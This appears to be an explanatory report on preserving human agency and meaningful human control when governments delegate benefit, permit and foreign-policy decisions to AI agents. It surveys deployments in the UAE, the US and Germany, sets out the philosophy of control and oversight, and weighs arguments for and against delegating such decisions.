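# Preserving human agency in decisions delegated to AI agents in public services and foreign policy

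## Which decisions are governments handing to AI agents?

Governments have begun to use AI agents to help decide who gets a benefit or a permit, how to audit a tax return, and what a diplomat should know before a negotiation. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal through a series of steps, with little direction between them. Delegating this work can save time and may make some decisions more accurate, but it can also weaken human agency, meaning people's ability to shape a decision by their own reasons and to change its outcome. How much of that ability people keep depends on which parts of a decision the agent takes over and what a person can still do afterwards.

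Mistakes are easier to correct in public services than in foreign policy. A tenant whose benefit claim is refused can appeal to a tribunal, which can correct the mistake. Foreign policy decisions are often secret, and an appeal can't undo a threat once another government has responded to it.

### What an AI agent is

The word "agent" has no universally accepted definition, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from CNIL, the French data protection authority. A February 2026 OECD paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, found about ten competing definitions and compared their common features. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, describes AI agents as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt when inputs or circumstances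 change. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for larger systems, usually several agents that co-ordinate, split up a task and work on it for long periods with minimal supervision. Governments don't reliably observe the distinction, and a ministry that announces agentic AI may mean a single assistant that looks things up for staff.

When a tenant loses a job and claims housing benefit, a fixed-rule program can handle part of the claim. Its programmers specified in advance how much a household with a given income and rent receives. The same figures always give the same answer, and anyone with the rulebook can retrace the calculation. A decision-support system produces a score, summary or recommendation, and perhaps flags that the declared income looks out of line with last year's. It leaves the decision to a caseworker, the official who handles individual files. An agent starts from a goal, such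 as settling the claim. It opens the file, finds that a payslip is missing, looks up the tax record, writes to the landlord about the rent, reads the reply and drafts an award letter. Nobody set these steps in advance, and they may differ for the next tenant.

An agent can also serve as decision support if the office limits it to making recommendations, because "agent" describes how a system works rather than where its work ends. Official announcements often don't distinguish between the two terms, so it is hard to tell from the word "agentic" alone whether a government has delegated a decision or acquired a better search tool.

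### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the person's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the agent can do all the preparation on the tenant's claim, but a caseworker must approve any payment or refusal before it goes out. With a human on the loop, the agent pays or refuses claims by itself while a caseworker monitors them and can stop or reverse a decision. With the human out of the loop, the agent settles the claim and nobody at the office looks at it. The tenant may still have a right of appeal, but is then responsible for noticing any mistake and may not realize there is one.

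These labels describe only permissions. A caseworker who approves each award within seconds counts as in the loop, as does one who reads the file. The labels don't indicate whether such a check amounts to meaningful human control (control that is real and not only formal).

### The stages of a decision

Most decisions have several stages, and an office can delegate any one of them without the others, but the phrase "human in the loop" suggests a single moment when somebody says yes or no.

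| Stage | In the housing benefit claim | What the agent does if the office delegates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering facts | Income, rent, who lives in the household | Searches tax and tenancy records, asks the tenant for missing papers |
| Framing options | Full award, partial award, refusal, a request for more evidence | Draws up the list of outcomes that the caseworker sees |
| Recommending | One outcome, with reasons | Proposes a partial award and drafts the reasons |
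| Deciding | The award or refusal that binds the office | Fixes the amount with legal effect |
| Carrying out | The payment and the letter | Orders the payment and sends the letter |
| Reviewing | A second look after a complaint or a spot check | Re-examines the file and confirms or changes the result |

Even when a caseworker makes the final decision, an AI agent can influence it by gathering the facts and framing the options. If the agent leaves out a hardship payment that the rules would allow, the caseworker never considers it. An office can also reverse these roles, with caseworkers interviewing the tenant and software calculating and paying the award.

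Decisions in a foreign ministry go through the same stages. Before a trade negotiation, somebody reads what the other governments have said, sketches ways the talks could go and suggests an opening position. A minister decides, an embassy delivers the message, and later somebody asks whether it worked. The biggest difference from the benefits office, where a tenant can force a review, is that hardly anyone outside the ministry can force one. By the time a review happens, the other side has already acted on the message.

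### Public services

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) notes that nearly all OECD governments already use AI in some form. Officials from several governments presented the working group on 25 September 2026. The group wants to understand how governing with agentic AI should work in practice. Its members see a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act to achieve goals. Their administrative traditions and laws differ, but they agree that AI capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

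The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, at least in its stated plans. On 23 April 2026 its Cabinet announced a framework to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's official text, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In the same statement he called AI an executive partner that would "support decisions". The text leaves unclear whether AI will make decisions itself or support the people who make them.

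Over the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in putting the new standards into effect and their mastery of AI tools. The prime minister's list does not include wrong decisions or successful appeals. A minister who slows a rollout to test it therefore risks a worse assessment, and under these criteria has nothing to fear from skipping the tests until something goes publicly wrong.

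So far, the UAE's project to deploy agentic AI has mostly produced committees, training and a few first tools. On 12 May the project team was still identifying requirements, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), although the stated aim was still models that make decisions independently. Later that month the Cabinet divided responsibilities among the ministries and began a training programme for 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

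The UAE also launched its first four agents in May, which Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services* presents as the start of live operation. One streamlines procurement, one checks data and helps with reviews in tax audits, and one manages IT services and helps technical teams with faults. The fourth, the "Customer Happiness" agent, supports decisions by finding information for the employees who answer the public. Going by these descriptions, none of the four makes binding decisions about residents' rights. The tax agent comes closest, since an audit can cost somebody money, but it is described only as checking data and helping with reviews. The outlet does not report how many cases any of the agents has handled.

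Official descriptions of the UAE's plans still differ on how much agents will decide without people. In August The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) described a model in which agents gain autonomy in execution and co-ordination while officials keep judgement over consequential matters. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a news agency report on a workshop for more than 100 officials, included the slogan "Human leads, AI enables". But on 2 September *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), on the government's portal, still described systems that would "analyse information, make decisions and carry out authorised tasks", with human support "when needed". Either description matters less to a claimant than which decisions count as consequential and who judges when a person needs human support. In May Computer Weekly quoted Ranjan, an analyst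 at the research firm IDC, urging governments to settle in advance which decisions software may take alone, which a person must review and which people must lead.

On the same September day, the Cabinet approved an AI adviser for itself. Al Amir reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that 32 specialised assistants will analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects, make recommendations and follow up on how ministries carry out Cabinet decisions. Ministers still make the decisions, but the system covers most of what comes before them and much of what comes after.

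The plans that would most directly affect residents have yet to start. In October the emirate of Dubai announced its own programme, which will assess hundreds of cases across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). In November the federal government unveiled Mira, a personal assistant that residents will be able to use from March 2027. Saseendran's *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* lists residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare among the first services, with the rest due by the end of 2027. Residents will explain what they need in any language, and Mira will find the right service, draw on records the government already holds, prepare the documents and "process service requirements". That phrase could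 cover anything from filling in a form to granting the permit.

On 25 November, two days after the unveiling, the Cabinet approved a full strategy, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. Its targets are to cut the time operations take by at least 50% and to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, though the 90% figure has no stated baseline. The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities will build and run their agents. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the government had signed up 17 partners for the effort by 27 November.

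The headline target became easier to meet between April and November. In the April text, the target was autonomous execution and decision-making across half of government. In the November text, it is models "supported by" agentic AI across half of the government's operations, services and procedures. Al Amir says federal entities ran 1,633 digital services in the past year, so half would be roughly 800. The government could reach that number without delegating any decisions if a service counts once an agent helps draft its letters, but the deployments reported by the end of November fall far short if an agent must settle cases alone.

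The United States has no comparable plan, but its agencies are buying agents and related tools one project at a time. They started with assistants that draft and summarise for employees. The CDC, the federal public health agency, reports that more than 10,000 of its staff have had over 3 million chats with its internal chatbot. The Energy Department runs a chatbot on a platform called Joulix.

The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances IT projects at federal agencies, has put about $83.4 million into four projects, according to Will's *New TMF investments* (2 October 2026). The largest, at $52.3 million, replaces an ageing payroll system at the Agriculture Department. Another $17.3 million will bring AI agents to the State Department. At the Transportation Department, $3.8 million will pay for AI that sorts complaints about airlines, detects duplicates and extracts public records.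 The fund promises that a person will review each automated decision, but doesn't specify whether the review will come before the decision takes effect, which would put the person in the loop, or afterwards, which would put them on the loop at best.

The remaining $10 million may matter most for delegation. It pays for merging ten of the Agriculture Department's environmental review systems into one and using AI to identify applications that qualify for the fastest review track. The fund expects about 78% of fast-track applications to go through in "near real time", where these reviews used to take weeks or months. Assigning a project to the fast track largely determines how much scrutiny it gets, and at that speed an official can hardly read each file first. Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026) that Rudolf Rojas, one of the department's IT managers,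 called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of a lack of staff.

### Foreign ministries

The largest known deployment in diplomacy is StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot. The department introduced it in 2024, and by June 2026 it had over 62,000 users and had reached 98% of US diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* reports that roughly 55,000 people have been trained in generative AI. Diplomats use the chatbot for research and drafting. In 2023, the department's staff produced an average of 6,300 cables (the formal reports that embassies send home) a day.

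Officials put the saving at about two hours per person per week. That figure deserves some caution because it is based on users' own reports and is hard to reconcile with the other figures in the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. Two hours a week for 62,000 people would come to more than 6 million hours a year, yet the fund projects nearly 2 million for 2026, or under 40 minutes per user per week. The higher figure may describe the most enthusiastic users. Both figures measure only time, and nobody has published a comparable figure for whether the cables got better or worse.

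In June 2025 the US State Department told staff in a cable that it would use its chatbot, StateChat, to help choose the members of its Foreign Service Selection Boards, the panels that decide on promotions, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). StateChat assists and does not decide, and people on the panels still judge their colleagues, but this use gives the software a part in choosing who those people are.

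Since October 2026 the department has officially called AI "super intelligence", so a search of its later documents needs both terms. One official now has the title of acting director of super intelligence workforce enablement, and new diplomats take an "SI module" on which tools to use and how not to use them. The term usually means a system far beyond human ability, but the department applies it to StateChat and a media monitoring tool called North Star.

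In 2021 the German government decided to put data labs inside the federal ministries, and 16 now exist, including one at the Federal Foreign Office. Raphael Leuner, a data scientist there, described the lab's work at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy*, 2026). The lab builds tools that search large collections of documents for other countries' positions and for the influence of companies, academics and campaign groups on a negotiation. It relies mainly on open-source models, which makes the ministry less dependent on one supplier, though Leuner worried that many of the leading open-source models now come from China. Asked about automation, Norman Schulz of the same ministry said that AI would not replace human decisions in foreign policy. The lab has automated part of the fact-gathering stage, and its negotiators depend on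 what the search finds.

Elsewhere, the recorded uses are mainly trials. WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, an NPR report from the time of OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, describes foreign ministries using AI for routine tasks such as speech-writing and mentions British work on planning negotiation scenarios. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has built a program called Strategic Headwinds to help shape talks on ending the war in Ukraine. Its researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's stance, and the program looks for terms that both sides might accept. Benjamin Jensen, who runs the lab behind it, said at the time that such use in real decisions was at a very early stage. Harvard's Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) urged the State Department to add negotiation modelling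 and predictive dashboards.

StateChat handles sensitive but not classified information, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026), so the published figures cannot show what officials use on classified networks, where much of the work on a serious crisis takes place. A benefits agency that automates its refusals will eventually hear from the people it refused, but a foreign ministry could delegate many decisions to AI before anyone outside noticed.

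The State Department is moving from a chatbot to agents. Its guide for other agencies, which Smith summarises in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (2026), places agents near the end of a seven-stage process, after a chatbot has spread through the workforce. The department's $17.3 million project began in July 2026. It will use agents to streamline the help desk and assist with research and scenario planning, and will let employees build their own agents. The fund expects the project to save more than 100,000 hours a year once fully running, and promises that a person will review "every automated decision". Such review is easy to picture at a help desk, where somebody can check that an agent has reset a password. It is harder for scenario planning, which is part of framing the options, because a reviewer can examine every scenario the agent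 produced without knowing which ones it left out.

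## What does it mean for people to stay in control of a delegated decision?

A person can have the final say on a decision and still have little influence over it. The concepts of human agency and meaningful human control distinguish real influence from the appearance of it. Human agency is something people have, while meaningful human control is a relationship between people and a system that acts for them.

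### Human agency

Human agency requires both having one's own reasons and being able to change the outcome. A caseworker who overturns every tenth recommendation to meet a quota changes outcomes, but not for her own reasons. A claimant may explain her circumstances in a long letter, but she has no influence on the decision if nobody at the office can act on what she wrote.

Other definitions are close to this one. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Agency* defines the term as the "practical capacity to translate autonomous choices into action with real effect", and says it depends on decision rights, usable controls, explanations, and ways to appeal or override a result. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, divide agency into the power to set a system's goals and final authority over crucial choices. They argue that if a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, the software must let the doctor change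 it and must then use the changed version. In government, these two powers usually belong to different people, since a minister sets the goals and a caseworker signs off on individual decisions.

Software can have agency in a different sense. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that make something an agent, including having goals, planning, learning and working without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner has a little agency in this sense, and an AI agent has much more. They hold that giving a machine more autonomy reduces human control or oversight. It plainly reduces step-by-step control, but philosophers who work on autonomous weapons have argued that people can keep another kind of control.

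### From weapons to a general theory

Once launched, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to Liu and Xu. The principle was that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the idea, but it still has no universally accepted definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective.

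Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders stay in control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before launch, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. A benefits office has much the same choice between having staff approve each decision and setting conditions under which an agent may proceed alone.

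*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops the theory that most later writers use. It starts from an account of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know he ought to help a stranger in danger outside but be unable to leave the house. He lacks control in this sense because he recognises the reason to help but can't act on it. The paper extends the "process" to include machines and the organisations around them, which gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

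The first is tracking, which requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. If those reasons changed, or the facts that bear on them, the system's behaviour would have to change too. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the way a thermometer's mercury follows the temperature of a room but not the humidity.

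Good results don't show that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. That person needn't be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

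The same person needs to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. A weapon's programmers might know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even though the two groups together know everything necessary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm. A welfare agency could easily have the same problem if its supplier knows that an agent misreads irregular wages but the director who signs for the results doesn't know this.

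On this theory, Roorda was right that control doesn't require a person to be present at each decision. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders following existing procedures would understand the weapons well enough. They also denied that presence guarantees control, since a person who only presses a button when a light comes on is in the loop but controls almost nothing.

Control in this sense doesn't make a decision good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, which is why the commander is guilty. The theory also doesn't specify whose reasons count as relevant, so people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. For a weapon, the chain of command narrows the candidates, but in government they include at least the operator, the designer and the legislature.

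### Whose control?

The official who decides has agency if her own judgement of the case can change the result. The person affected has agency if he can supply facts, give his side and get a wrong decision corrected. A claimant who is over the income limit can have all of these opportunities and still lose. The political community, meaning the citizens in whose name the government acts, has agency if it can set the rules, find out how officials and AI agents apply them, and change them.

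Any one of the three can have control while the other two have none. Imagine a ruler who tells an AI agent to cut benefits in a region that voted against him. The agent does so, and would stop if he changed his mind. He understands the system and knows that he is responsible for the cuts. On one reading, both conditions hold, as they do for the commander, yet the citizens have no say. A critic could reply that the relevant reasons are the citizens', so the tracking condition fails. Both answers are consistent with the theory, so a government's promise that "humans remain in control" is inadequate unless it specifies which humans.

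If a parliament passes an exact formula and a program applies it faithfully, the community's decision governs every case, but the caseworker has no discretion (lawful freedom to choose between outcomes). A caseworker with very wide discretion may ignore both the parliament and the claimant. Liu and Xu want the values in an AI system to come from collective choice rather than from its programmers. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) add that records of an agent's actions are of little use to the people affected unless they have recognised standing to challenge those actions and the resources to do so.

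In foreign policy, the people affected by a decision often live in another country, where they can neither vote on it nor appeal against it, and secrecy may keep the government's own citizens from learning of it for decades. When the decision is made, the officials involved may be the only people with any agency over it.

### What control is not

Oversight is the term most easily confused with control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system by monitoring it and intervening when necessary. An overseer can do this well without any influence over the system's goals. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if they want to prevent harm. By that standard, a commander who plans an unlawful attack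 has control but would not be an effective overseer.

An overseer may also have no control. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. AI agents often ask their own users for approval as they work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the same person is then both user and overseer.

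Accountability means having to answer for a result, and people can be accountable for decisions they don't control. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes police officers who search air passengers picked out by an algorithm. The officers could in theory ignore its suggestions, but in practice they follow them, partly because the police use the searches to test and adjust the algorithm. The officers were personally liable for mistakes, but there was no comparable framework for holding the software's developers liable. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation" because a person takes part without really deciding.

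Some accountability without control may be reasonable, though. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever puts an agent to work should have to explain a harm within their area of duty even if they could not have foreseen it. They separate this duty to explain from blame, which a good explanation can remove. Their view is attractive for government, where a family deserves an explanation whether or not somebody was careless. It does not justify making a junior official answer for a system she couldn't influence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns against adding a human to a process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

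Transparency and consent do not by themselves give people control over a delegated decision. If an agency publishes how its agent works and sends each claimant a full explanation, the claimant knows more but can change nothing unless somebody has to consider a reply. A family that ticks a box to allow automated processing gives permission but gains no influence over the decision, and it hardly has a choice if refusing means going without the money.

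### What a person needs in practice

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. Wagner proposes seven signs that distinguish a real decision from quasi-automation, including the time available, the person's qualifications and whether they ever change a result. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask which options people have, what data they see, how long they get and what accountability follows. The lists overlap heavily, and for government decisions they can be combined into roughly six requirements.

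A person needs the authority to refuse and the ability to use it without suffering for it. Wagner's police officers had formal authority to refuse. If an office treats each disagreement as a delay that needs justifying, its caseworkers will learn to agree.

To stay in control of a delegated decision, people need information about the case, including some that doesn't come from the agent. If all their information comes from the agent, they can check only whether its recommendation fits its own summary. Sterz and colleagues hold that people need only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it.

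Competence includes knowledge of both the subject of the decision and the AI system. EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists expertise as one of the things an operator must have. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. They give the example of a manager who may reject any job candidate an AI system recommends but merely signs the list. The manager has full authority but lacks the ability to use it because he plays no real part in the assessment.

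Time is the easiest of the six to measure. According to a Frontex figure cited by Wagner, guards at the EU's borders have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He also cites research in which drivers of self-driving cars needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. No comparable figure exists for reviewing a benefit file, and the time needed would vary enormously from one file to another. Attention limits what people can do with the time they have. Sterz and colleagues note that some monitoring jobs are so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

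The alternatives have to be real. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that doesn't work. People may also notice when they lack a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended in a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash.

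Finally, somebody must have the power to reverse the decision soon enough for the reversal to matter. Public services can meet this requirement more often than the others, but foreign ministries often can't meet it.

Missing even one of the six conditions can leave a person without control. A caseworker with an hour for each file and full authority to refuse still can't make an informed decision if the file lacks the decisive payslip.

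### One family's benefit under four arrangements

Suppose a family of four receives a monthly benefit. In March the father's pay is far above the income limit because his employer has paid him wages it owed from the previous year. The law allows the office to spread such back pay over the months in which he earned it. If the office does so, the family stays under the limit and keeps its benefit. The agent looks only at the monthly total and concludes that the benefit should end.

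| Arrangement | How the benefit ends | What the caseworker can change beforehand | How the family can correct the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | The caseworker writes and issues the decision | The facts, the reasons and the result | Answer her questions, or appeal |
| Approval of each case | The caseworker approves the agent's finished decision | The result, if she finds the problem | Reach her before she approves, or appeal |
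| Review by exception | The agent ends it unless it refers the case to a person | Only the cases it refers | Notice the mistake and appeal |
| Full automation | The agent ends it | Nothing | Notice the mistake and appeal |

If the agent can only advise, it sends the caseworker a note that the family's income has passed the limit. She still has to establish the facts and give her own reasons, so she will probably ask about the sudden increase. The agent's mistake then leads only to a telephone call. The agent still influences which cases she examines, because she may never open the file of a family it doesn't flag. She could also copy the note into her decision, which would leave the family no better off than under full automation.

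Requiring approval of each case puts a human in the loop. The family's benefit continues until the caseworker approves ending it, so a backlog works in their favour. But she is now reviewing a complete letter with a plausible reason, and to help the family she has to think of a fact the letter leaves out. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this kind of control is the strongest and the slowest, and it degrades into rubber-stamping (approval without examination) when there are too many cases.

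Review by exception reverses the default, so the benefit stops unless someone intervenes. The agent refers only cases that it classes as unusual or uncertain. It classes this one as ordinary because it does not treat the back pay as relevant, so the caseworker never sees the file. Much of her control has passed to whoever decided what counts as unusual, perhaps a manager or an engineer at the supplier. If that person had set the agent to refer every case in which income doubles within a month, the family's case would probably have reached a caseworker. Such seemingly technical settings determine which families get a human decision.

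Under full automation, human control depends on what people did before the agent decided the case. Both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions could hold, even though nobody read the family's file, if the ministry told the agent how to treat back pay, tested the result and named an official who understands the system and answers for it. The family would then do better than with a hurried caseworker. If nobody thought about back pay, the family has to discover the mistake itself.

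The political community also has a stake in this. Parliament wrote that the office "may" spread back pay, which left the choice to officials in each case. An agent that never spreads it replaces their discretion with a fixed rule that parliament didn't pass. Caseworkers who approve its letters without reading them apply the same rule, though less consistently. One advantage of the automated version for citizens is that a single instruction can correct it everywhere once somebody finds the problem.

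How much an appeal helps the family depends on what happens while they wait. If payments stop at once and the tribunal takes five months, winning restores the money but not a home lost over unpaid rent. An office that keeps paying until the appeal is decided may give the family more control than one that adds another approval screen for its caseworkers.

### Three hard cases

An official who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. That is six times as long as Frontex's border guard gets. It may be plenty of time to confirm a change of address, but it is very unlikely to be enough to decide whether to end a family's benefit. Wagner would also look at how often she disagrees with the machine, because someone who almost always agrees probably lacks agency. But a low rate of disagreement can be misleading on its own. If the agent is wrong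 once in 200 cases, a perfect reviewer would reject only two of the day's 400 recommendations.

Tracking suggests a better test, which is whether she would have decided differently if one of those files had contained a good reason to refuse. If she wouldn't have, her 400 signatures add no control over the cases beyond the agent's, and responsibility traces mainly to the manager who set the workload, though some may stay with her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should inspect the cockpit before take-off. An official who could have objected to the workload and didn't has neglected that duty, though it is hard to blame her much if she would have lost her job for objecting.

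Like Roorda, a minister who sets the goal but never sees a case is in control from a distance, if at all. Baum and colleagues distinguish the immediate reasons for a single act from the broader plans and commitments behind it, and an agent can follow those reasons while violating the broader plans. In their example, an agent that manages a professor's calendar declines meetings, each for a sensible reason. After a week, most of the people it has turned away are students who needed supervision, which the professor would never have wanted. Likewise, if a minister asks only for fewer wrongful payments, each of the agent's steps could look defensible even though most of the people it cuts off have irregular wages.

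To prevent this, Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write down the purposes, limits and values that should guide the agent, and the conditions for handing a case back to a human. That person would then look for patterns across many cases and revise the instructions. A minister who actually does this controls the policy. But Baum and colleagues admit that the paperwork can become a ritual that creates only an illusion of control, and their account covers only a single person supervising agents, whereas a ministry has many people. Even a conscientious minister doesn't control the decision in an individual family's case, so someone else who knows the family's circumstances must be able to change it.

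The case of the diplomat who picks from options written by an agent is the hardest of the three. Suppose the agent offers three replies to a neighbouring government's troop movements: a public warning, a private warning and new sanctions. The embassy will send whichever reply the diplomat picks, so these aren't strictly pseudo-options, but all three are forms of pressure. If an offer of talks would have served the ministry's aims better, the diplomat still chose freely among the three, but the agent had largely made the decision by leaving talks off the list.

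Ministers keep some control over decisions even when human advisers write the options. One difference with an AI agent is that a minister can usually question a human adviser and find out whether they share an understanding of what matters. Baum and colleagues point out that people who delegate to other people rely on such conversations and on years of common training, and that neither is reliably available with an AI agent. If an agent leaves talks off a list of foreign policy options, its explanation may be fluent without showing what produced the list.

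Whether the diplomat has control therefore depends on what happens before the choice. The agent must be one that would have written different options if the ministry's aims had been different. The diplomat must also know enough from other sources to notice that the offer of talks is missing, and have time to add it. If any of these conditions is not met, the diplomat controls which message goes out but not the policy it expresses.

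## Why should a person decide if an AI agent decides better?

Keeping a person in control of a decision takes money and staff time, and the person may decide worse than the agent would. If an agent would have spread the father's back pay correctly and a tired caseworker would not, the family loses its benefit when the decision is left to her. Anyone who still wants her to decide needs a reason that holds even in that case.

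### The case for delegation

Human officials treat like cases differently. US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) reports that differences between judges then grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. One study it cites found that a defendant could get six more months in prison just for being assigned a harsh judge. A family's benefit may likewise depend on which official handles its case.

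Officials also make mistakes that software can avoid. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, trace well-documented government errors to the limits of human thinking and group decisions, and blame some for major tragedies. Huq cites research which estimated that an algorithm could cut the share of repeat offenders among people released after domestic violence arrests from 20% to 10%. He adds that other researchers doubt anyone can predict whether a particular person will be violent.

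Speed matters to claimants as well as treasuries, because some people wait years for a decision. Nevada planned to use AI to cut the time needed for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). The software would draft the ruling, and a human referee would sign or revise it. The department would investigate each time a referee disagreed with the draft. That could help it find faults in the software, but it also gives referees a reason to sign rather than revise.

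Software may also be easier to correct. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that once someone finds a fault in an algorithm, they may be able to fix it in a way that wouldn't work with people. If forty caseworkers mishandle back pay, for example, they all need retraining, and some will forget what they were taught.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for years that automated government can fit existing US administrative law. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) expected machine learning to make government more accurate and efficient and to reduce human bias. But the law requires agencies to give reasons, and machine-learning systems are hard to explain. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) responds that an inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate,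 but needn't explain how it works. An agency could similarly describe what its algorithm is for and show that it performs at least as well as the existing process.

He also thinks automation could make government more democratic. A legislature that relies on thousands of officials can expect some of them to shirk or follow their own preferences. An algorithm needs a precisely specified goal, which might push lawmakers to state more clearly what they want.

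The thermometer comparison works better for some decisions than others. An inspector can check one thermometer against another, but nobody has an independent instrument that measures whether a family deserves a hardship payment. If an agency tests its agent against past rulings, it will count its caseworkers' habitual mistakes as correct answers. The family also can't learn from a general description of the system why its back pay counted as income.

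Most of this evidence comes from programs that predict one thing, such as reoffending, and little comes from agents that handle a whole case. Huq limits his argument to high-volume decisions with enough historical data to support predictions. Benefit claims often fit that description, so a benefits agency can test whether an agent decides better. Foreign policy decisions rarely fit it, and a foreign ministry mostly can't run such a test, because serious crises are few, each is unlike the last, and nobody learns what would have happened if the minister had chosen differently.

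There are six main arguments for keeping people in charge even if an AI agent decides better. Three of them, from responsibility, a right to a human decision and unforeseen cases, depend partly on agents making mistakes, so they weaken as agents improve. The other three, from legitimacy, officials' moral agency and cumulative loss, would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake.

### Legitimacy

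A benefits office is allowed to stop a family's income because parliament passed a law and an elected minister answers for how the office applies it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, start from Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials answer to superiors in a chain. In a democracy, that chain ends with elected representatives. They argue that an AI agent can't be part of the chain because nobody can hold it to account. Officials respond to penalties because they care about their jobs, income and freedom. A developer can make an agent respond to penalties too, but can just as easily make it stop. If public power is legitimate only when those who use it answer to the public, an agent shouldn't make the final decision, however good its decisions are.

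Coglianese's point about shirking officials is a serious objection. If Parliament voted to automate benefit decisions, an accurate agent would carry out the law more faithfully than the caseworkers did. On this view, legitimacy comes from the vote, and better agents increase that legitimacy.

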